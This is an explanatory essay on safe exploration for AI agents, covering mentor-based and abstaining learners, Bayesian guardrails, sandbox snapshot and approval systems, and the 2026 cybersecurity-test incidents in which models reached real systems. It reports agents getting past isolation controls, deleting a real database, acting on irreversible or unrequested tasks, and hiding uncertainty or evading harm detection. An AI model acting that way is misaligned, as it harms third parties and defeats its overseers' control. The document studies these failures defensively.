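With ten quantities, the agent asks for help on more than half of its steps in a run of one million. Halving its average regret would take about 4.2 trillion steps, roughly 133,000 years at one step a second. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is barely better than none when the number of quantities is large.

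The exponent comes from having to cover a space with many dimensions, as in SafeOpt, rather than from irreversible harm. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm for infinitely many states, by Ortner and Ryabko, has the same exponent although it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it does not have to cover the whole space by asking questions.

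The theorem also requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The agent must observe the state fully and measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

### Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

Some experiments on this use CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the training is equally consistent with "get the coin" and "go to the right". A trained agent collects the coin there about 95% of the time, but when the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall.

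Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests in which such an agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The tests compared several rules for when to ask, based on how many points the agent earned for a given amount of help. Two sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked whenever its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level took.

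Plaut thinks the sophisticated detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than they usually have to detect. He also explains that asking at every step worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that is doing damage cannot wait a while before asking for help. All the methods had moderate success at best, so the theorem's assumption of a perfect detector is demanding even in a simple game.

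### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only choose between acting and abstaining. At each step, it receives an input, such as a description of a patient. If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it acts, it follows an existing policy and gets a reward of at most 1, but its losses can be arbitrarily large. The policy works well on one familiar input, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

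The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar input, with a radius of ln T for a run of T steps, and divides it into small cells. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it acts unless past results from the same cell show that acting there loses on average. Liaw and Plaut prove that, for any fixed distribution of inputs, total regret grows more slowly than T.

This is much less cautious than SafeOpt, which tries a setting only once it has evidence that the setting is safe. Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm keeps acting until it has evidence that acting is harmful. With one input quantity, L = 1 and a million steps, the region extends about 13.8 units in each direction and has about 2,760 cells. The agent acts the first time an input falls in any cell, and near the edge a single action could lose almost 14. Spread over a million steps, these losses are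 small if they are financial, but if they are injuries to patients, a method that allows thousands of trial actions without evidence of safety is unacceptable.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a loss in their model is irreparable only relative to the length of the run, because any loss stops mattering in a long enough run. Death is irreparable however long the run, so they suggest studying traps as well.

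They also prove that caution cannot always work. Suppose that in a run of T steps every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, and that there are two possible worlds. In one, acting always earns 1. In the other, acting on these inputs loses LT − 1. Acting on the familiar input earns the same in both worlds, so, as with hidden hazards, the agent's chance of ever acting is the same in both.

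With T = 1,000 and L = 1, an agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the good world, and one that acts even once loses 999 in the bad world. If the two worlds are equally likely, every strategy has an expected regret of at least 499.5. The regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret approaches zero.

SafeOpt avoids this because it chooses its own trials and can move outwards from the seed in small steps. A doctor's next patient, or a software agent's next request, may be far from anything familiar, with no intermediate cases to learn from.

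Abstaining also replaces the safe seed, but only where doing nothing is harmless. It suits a program that recommends loans, since a person can handle the cases it abstains on.

### Refusing what a plausible theory calls harmful

A person who has never mixed bleach and ammonia can refuse to do it because a theory of chemistry predicts a toxic gas. Some proposals give an agent many such theories and have it decide using the ones that predict worse outcomes. The theories replace the slope limit as the link between past observations and untried actions.

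Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst of the theories it finds plausible. Suppose it puts 90% on a theory under which a new plan earns a reward of 1 and 10% on a theory under which the plan earns 0, while staying put earns 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian agent follows the plan because its expected reward is 0.9. A pessimistic agent that counts both theories as plausible stays put because the plan could earn 0. It would rarely learn anything new by itself, so it lets a mentor choose some of its actions.

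In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep the safety check separate from the agent. Their oracle only estimates the risk of each action that the agent proposes, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They assume that exactly one of the oracle's theories is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories may overrule the right one. The highest risk that any theory predicts is always at least as high as the true risk, but if the guardrail relied on it, a single far-fetched theory could block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory's prediction by how plausible the theory is.

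Their rule picks the theory for which probability × predicted harm is largest, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate of the risk. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 8% | 50% | 0.04 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The average prediction is about 6%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action. Under the rule, B has the largest product, so the estimate is 50% and the guardrail blocks the action. If later evidence lowers B to 0.1% and C to 0.01%, A has the largest product, the estimate falls to 0.1%, and the action can go ahead.

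Bengio and colleagues prove that, when the observations are independent draws from the same source, the estimate eventually stays at or above the true risk, but the theorem gives no time by which this must happen. In the example, if C is the true theory, the first estimate is 50% when the true risk is 90%.

An agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, and the paper derives separate bounds for such data. One of these bounds has a short proof. Let w be the true theory's starting probability. Let R be the probability that the whole list of theories, weighted by their starting probabilities, gave to the data so far, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to the same data. The average value of R is 1 at every step, and the probability that a ratio of this kind ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The current probability of the true theory is w/R, so with probability at least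 1 − δ it never falls below δw.

The guardrail can then block any action that is too dangerous according to any theory whose probability is at least δw. If w is 1% and δ is 5%, the cut-off is 0.05%, and up to 2,000 theories could meet it at once. A smaller δ makes the guarantee stronger, but more theories can then rule out actions, so the agent can do less.

This approach doesn't require trying the dangerous action or having a sensor that records harm at every step. Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model that encodes human preferences could judge which outcomes are harmful, though perhaps unreliably. They leave to future work how to produce data with information about harm. They note that an agent could try to reach situations where harm occurs but the system doesn't record it. For realistic problems, calculating the probabilities of all the theories would take far more computing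 power than anyone has, so a real oracle would have to approximate them.

### If the true theory is not on the list

The bounds require the true theory to start with a nonzero probability. Bengio and colleagues explain that if it starts with none and the observations are independent, the probabilities settle on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is roughly how badly a theory predicts the data on average. Such a theory can predict most of the data well and still be badly wrong about the one rare event that matters.

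Suppose that each day a machine has a 56% chance of a harmless fault and, independently, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. The oracle has two theories, both wrong. The first has the right chance for the fault but puts the accident at one in a million. The second has the right chance for the accident but puts the fault at 50%. The relative entropy is about 0.0059 per day for the first theory and 0.0072 for the second, so the oracle comes to trust the first, which understates the chance of an accident a thousandfold.

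The cautious rule delays this but does not prevent it. If the theories start out equally likely, the rule switches to the dangerous one after about 5,300 days on average. By then, about five accidents will have happened.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the truth, which is why Cohen and Hutter, like Bengio and colleagues, work with very large sets. But a longer list also leaves less starting probability for each theory. This lowers w and the cut-off δw, so more theories can rule out an action. As with SafeOpt's smoothness assumptions, the total risk is at most δ plus the probability that the list omits the truth.

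### Objections to relying on a mentor

Most of these proposals need a mentor somewhere, and mentors have limits.

**The mentor may be wrong.** In the late 1940s, an agent learning from doctors would have learned to prescribe DES. By the standard of Plaut and colleagues' theorem, that agent would have succeeded, because the theorem compares an agent with its mentor. Their approach accepts imperfect mentors, and an agent that does no worse than current practice may still be useful. Kosoy's advisor may perform poorly but must never enter a trap, a standard people do not meet. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip on each action has a 63% chance of making at least one in a million actions, and an agent that treats whatever its mentor might do as safe could repeat it.

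**The mentor may be too slow.** An agent that acts once a second and asks for help on 3% of steps needs about 2,600 answers a day. Plaut replies that asking for help takes far less supervision than constant monitoring, so one person could look after many agents. While waiting for an answer, the agent could do nothing or follow a fallback policy. But the fallback has to be safe in whatever situation the agent has reached, so the agent again needs a safe seed, in the same form as SOOPER's prior policy. Plaut also argues that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead people to deploy them unsupervised anyway, which is one reason he studies abstaining.

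In the Atari experiments, a person had to recognise each dangerous action in time to block it. Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better solution when the mentor can do that, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt it will work in complex environments, where a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so could not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it. This is a good argument for letting the mentor act instead of asking for approval. But letting the mentor act does not protect Mentee when it acts alone, since its own plan may be one the mentor would never have thought of.

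**The mentor may understand less than the agent.** Plaut and colleagues' agent only copies what the mentor would do, so it stays within the mentor's competence and never needs the mentor to judge a plan. But the theorem does not guarantee better performance than the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can do better by combining actions that the advisor takes separately. This requires that the advisor sometimes takes each of those actions and that the agent can observe everything that matters about its situation. For example, the agent can safely pour ammonia into a bucket only if it can tell that there is no bleach in it.

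**The agent may not want to ask.** Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong goals would hide its uncertainty. He proposes training agents to be uncertain about their goals, so that asking helps them, but this depends on the training working. The agent's actions can also make the mentor unreliable. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows for "corrupt" states that affect both the advisor and the reward signal, but an agent can rely on its advisor to keep it out of these states only if the advisor knows to avoid them.

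### What each substitute still needs

| Condition that is missing | Substitute | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A safe seed | Mentee lets a mentor do all the exploring | The mentor avoids disaster. The true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities considered. Mentee does not destroy itself when acting alone. |
| A safe seed, where mistakes are irreversible | Kosoy's agent takes only actions that its advisor might take | The advisor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally. The list of hypotheses is finite and includes the truth. |
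| A safe seed and a known slope limit | Plaut and colleagues' agent asks in unfamiliar situations | Answers carry over between similar states. The agent measures similarity perfectly and knows a simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor always answers in time. |
| A safe seed for every new situation | Liaw and Plaut's agent abstains far from familiar inputs | Doing nothing is harmless. The slope limit and the noise level are known. Limited losses are acceptable. |
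| A slope limit and a safety reading at every trial | Bengio and colleagues' oracle blocks actions that a plausible theory predicts to be harmful | The true theory is on the list. The data carry information about harm. Somebody can calculate or closely approximate the probabilities. |

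## The conditions applied to an AI agent that works with software

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its software. The agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments. It learns by trying things, and the company wants it to do no unacceptable harm while it learns. SafeOpt offers a similar guarantee, so the company could begin by listing the inputs SafeOpt needs.

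### Filling in the inputs

SafeOpt needs a fixed set of settings, each with its own safety value. An agent's commands can't serve as the settings, because a command has no safety value of its own. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean && make", which is meant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. Depending on another file in the same folder, it may delete only files that the next build will recreate, or it may delete the source code and its entire history. A setting therefore has to be a command together with the state of the machine, so the set of settings changes whenever anybody edits a file.

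The company can define the safety function as money lost, failed requests to its website, or records that nobody can restore. If the threshold is zero lost records, every harmless action sits exactly at the threshold, and with no safety margin SafeOpt can certify nothing beyond the seed. Tolerating 100 lost records creates a margin, but it is too small to help. A database command that deletes one order will delete all of them if the agent leaves off the condition at the end. With two million orders and a distance of 1 between the two commands, the Lipschitz constant L has to be about two million, so a margin of 100 certifies only settings within 0.00005 of one already known to be safe.

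The seed, the list of actions already known to be safe, is the easiest input to supply, because staff and scripts have done many things safely for years. But the list goes out of date. A rebuild that was safe yesterday may delete the source code today if someone has changed the file that controls it.

**The distance.** As the crontab example showed, the distance has to compare commands by their effects, and the company would first have to find out what those effects are.

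### Five actions

Some parts of the agent's work fit the conditions much better than others.

| Action | Can a reading come before the harm? | Could it be a seed? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a log | Partly, by checking the log for secrets | Usually | There is nothing to undo unless secrets get out |
| Editing a copy under version control | Yes, from tests and the list of changed lines | Yes | Yes, for the files that version control tracks |
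| Deleting a database that has no backup | No | No | No |
| E-mailing a customer | No, the customer's reaction comes afterwards | Only for messages that staff have already approved | No |
| Installing an outside package | Yes, in a sealed copy of the system | Only for a version that somebody has examined | Its changes to files, but not anything it has sent out |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Under this definition, sending content to an outsider is irreversible even if the agent can delete the stored message.

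Reading a log doesn't change it, but it can make the agent's later actions more dangerous, because the log may contain passwords or customers' details. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. So whether an e-mail is safe depends on what the agent did earlier, whereas SafeOpt's proof requires that earlier trials not change the results of later ones.

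The database could be restored after deletion if the agent first made a backup that it could not delete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test version of the system when it deleted the real database and its backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the data.

### Trying a command before it counts

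SafeOpt measures the result of a trial only after the trial has had its effect. An agent that works with software can do better, because a computer can run a command on a state and later restore that state.

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, which checks the effects of each command an agent runs before keeping the changes. CAPER first takes a snapshot of the agent's container, a sealed-off software environment. It then runs the command with the network switched off and records which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted. A second language model, the approver, compares this record with the user's request. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

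CAPER therefore has a measurement for the exact command, and needs neither a distance nor a slope limit. But it requires all the harm to stay inside the container and show up in the record.

The researchers tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary request can lead to harm such as a leaked password. Without any approval step, 19.7% of runs ended in harm. Five systems that judged commands by their text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and CAPER reduced it to 6.7%.

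In a second test, the harm was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version was always a mistake.

| What the approver had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
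| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observation, but they left the approver so uncertain that it also blocked most of the harmless commands. A guardrail that blocks any action that would be harmful under a plausible theory has the same weakness.

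CAPER observes only one run of each command. A malicious tool could detect that it is in a sealed container, or delay its damage, and neither benchmark included such a tool. CAPER also cannot undo anything that leaves the container, such as the e-mail to the customer.

### What undo leaves behind

YoloFS, another system in the same tests, shows the agent what has changed after each command and leaves any undoing to the agent. In the second test, the agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and by the paper's figures only three of those ended in harm. In 33 of the other 36 runs, the agent undid nothing, often because it saw no need to, and the harm remained.

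Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original, which erased the later edit in every case. Merging the versions instead kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph and left the decision to a person if both edits were on the same line. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added.

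Version control covers only part of a machine. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved an agent's progress partway through a repair job that depended on a database outside version control. New agents that started from a full snapshot finished the job in four of five attempts, while those that had only the saved changes to files failed all five. The test was small and used one specially built task, and Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the snapshot software. But the difference is easy to explain, because the saved file changes did not include the database. Undoing an agent's work has the same limit. If the agent damages the database, restoring the files does not repair it.

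Snapshots also have to be restored at the right moment. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) proposes a system that takes a snapshot before a package installation but restores it only if the command reports an error. A package that steals passwords can install without an error, so its changes would stay.

### Limits, lists and approval

Some harms have a worst case that the company can set in advance. If the payment system blocks anything over 50 euros and stops after 20 payments a day, the agent can spend at most 1,000 euros a day. If somebody checks the account every week, at most 7,000 euros can be misspent before anyone notices. A company that can bear this loss needs no smoothness assumption, because every possible sequence of payments stays within the limit. But the limit covers only the money that leaves the account, and a 50-euro payment could still start a contract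 that costs far more.

A list of permitted operations gives SafeOpt its fixed set of options, as long as each entry is narrow. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database command beginning with SELECT, the word for reading data, may not be harmless, because it can also call functions that change things. They recommend listing the exact forms that are safe, and their software treats every operation it does not recognise as irreversible.

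A company could go further and block every action that it cannot undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. People had written down in advance how to reverse each operation, and the gate blocked any operation without an adequate reversal method. Task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The strongest agent's scores fell in all three businesses, from 0.383 to 0.173 in the shop. The gate may have prevented enough harm to justify the lower scores, but the tests cannot show this because the scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm.

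The usual compromise is to have a person approve irreversible actions. *Parallax* (2026) recommends this for actions that affect outside systems, such as sending e-mails. The difficulty is the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At 1,000 tasks a day and ten seconds per request, one person would spend more than four hours a day approving requests. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but a person who nearly always says yes may stop reading them.

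Being able to undo an agent's actions can also weaken supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that users have less reason to watch their agents if somebody else bears the cost of reversing mistakes.

### Whether agents notice what they cannot undo

The company would need fewer rules if the agent could recognise irreversible actions and ask about them. Ji and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a program or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through shared systems. Five combinations of model and agent software each received all 2,208 instructions in isolated containers and could act without confirmation.

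The agents acted on 65.5% of the contained tasks and 64.0% of the irreversible ones, so the danger barely affected whether they acted. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted did what the user wanted and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% did, and 75.1% affected the wrong thing. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be more careful.

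*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were about equally cautious whether or not their actions would change something. They declined 63.0% of the tasks where their actions would change something and 62.0% of the tasks that only required information.

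Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them. In the tasks where the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output. A better sensor would not have helped in those cases, because the agent had the information it needed and went ahead anyway.

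Agents also do things that nobody requested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the results of about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took such actions at a rate of 0.0% when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

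The agent program can make a model more likely to ask the user a question. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the same model asked in 31.8% of runs with one program and 10.5% with another. The researchers suspect that the first program makes asking easier. But an agent that treats reversible and irreversible actions alike is a poor judge of which ones need approval, so the company should attach the approval rule to the operation itself.

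### Test environments that turned out to be open

Snapshots and sealed copies make exploration safe only if the agent cannot act outside them. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents' task was to break into computers, which is harmless in a closed exercise, and the models ran with their usual safeguards switched off or reduced so that the testers could measure their abilities.

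| Organisation | What people took for granted | What proved false | What the agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Controls isolated the models from the internet | The models got past the controls | Part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, Hugging Face and other outside systems |
| Anthropic | The test environment had no internet access | A wrong setting had left it connected | Real systems of three organisations |
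| UK AI Security Institute | Agents with internet access would keep to the exercise | In 10 of 122 runs, they did not | Real people and organisations, with no known harm |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test they were taking, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs, which OpenAI missed or failed to act on, that models were breaking out of their test environments.

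After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) adds that this happened in six runs, and that the models' instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

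The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet. Seventeen came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. Its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

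In all three cases, people wrongly believed that the seed was safe. "Attack whatever you find" is a safe policy in a closed network, just as 50 mg per kilogram of TGN1412 was a safe dose for monkeys. OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong about the network. The institute knew that its network was open but misjudged how the agents would behave there.

### Configuration or behaviour

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. On this view, the models did what they had been told to do in what they had been told was a simulation, and a wrong network setting turned the exercise into a real break-in. The remedy would then be to check the settings, and the incidents would show little about how an agent would behave while maintaining a company's software with its normal safeguards on.

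This explains Anthropic's incidents better than it explains the others. The institute's internet access was intentional, and OpenAI's models got past controls meant to contain them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded its incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend, as of security. Even in Anthropic's case, the wrong setting may not be the whole explanation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

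Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- **A deliberate opening.** Researchers could run the same exercise with a way out to a simulated internet, where clear signs mark the targets as real and off limits. If nearly all agents stop at the signs, the wrong setting explains most of the harm. If many carry on, their behaviour matters too.
- **Rates for each model.** Agents that have the same access but differ widely in how often they misuse it differ in behaviour. The 17 actions by one model point this way, but a fair comparison needs the number of runs for each model.
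- **What happens after the repairs.** If the cause was a wrong setting, correcting it should end the incidents. If agents then find other ways out of differently built environments, the cause lies partly in how they search.
- **Ordinary work.** The tests would have to include maintenance tasks with the usual safeguards on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, a claim that outside researchers could check.

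SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't hold if the seed is unsafe, whether a bad setting or an agent's behaviour made it so, because the first trial can do harm either way. The cause matters a great deal to the company, though. The company can keep the risk from a bad network setting low by checking the setting before every run. If agents search for ways out, the risk grows as they get better at searching, and an environment that held last year's agent may not hold this year's. The company can prepare for both by keeping working passwords and customer data out of the test environment, so that an agent that gets out can do less harm.
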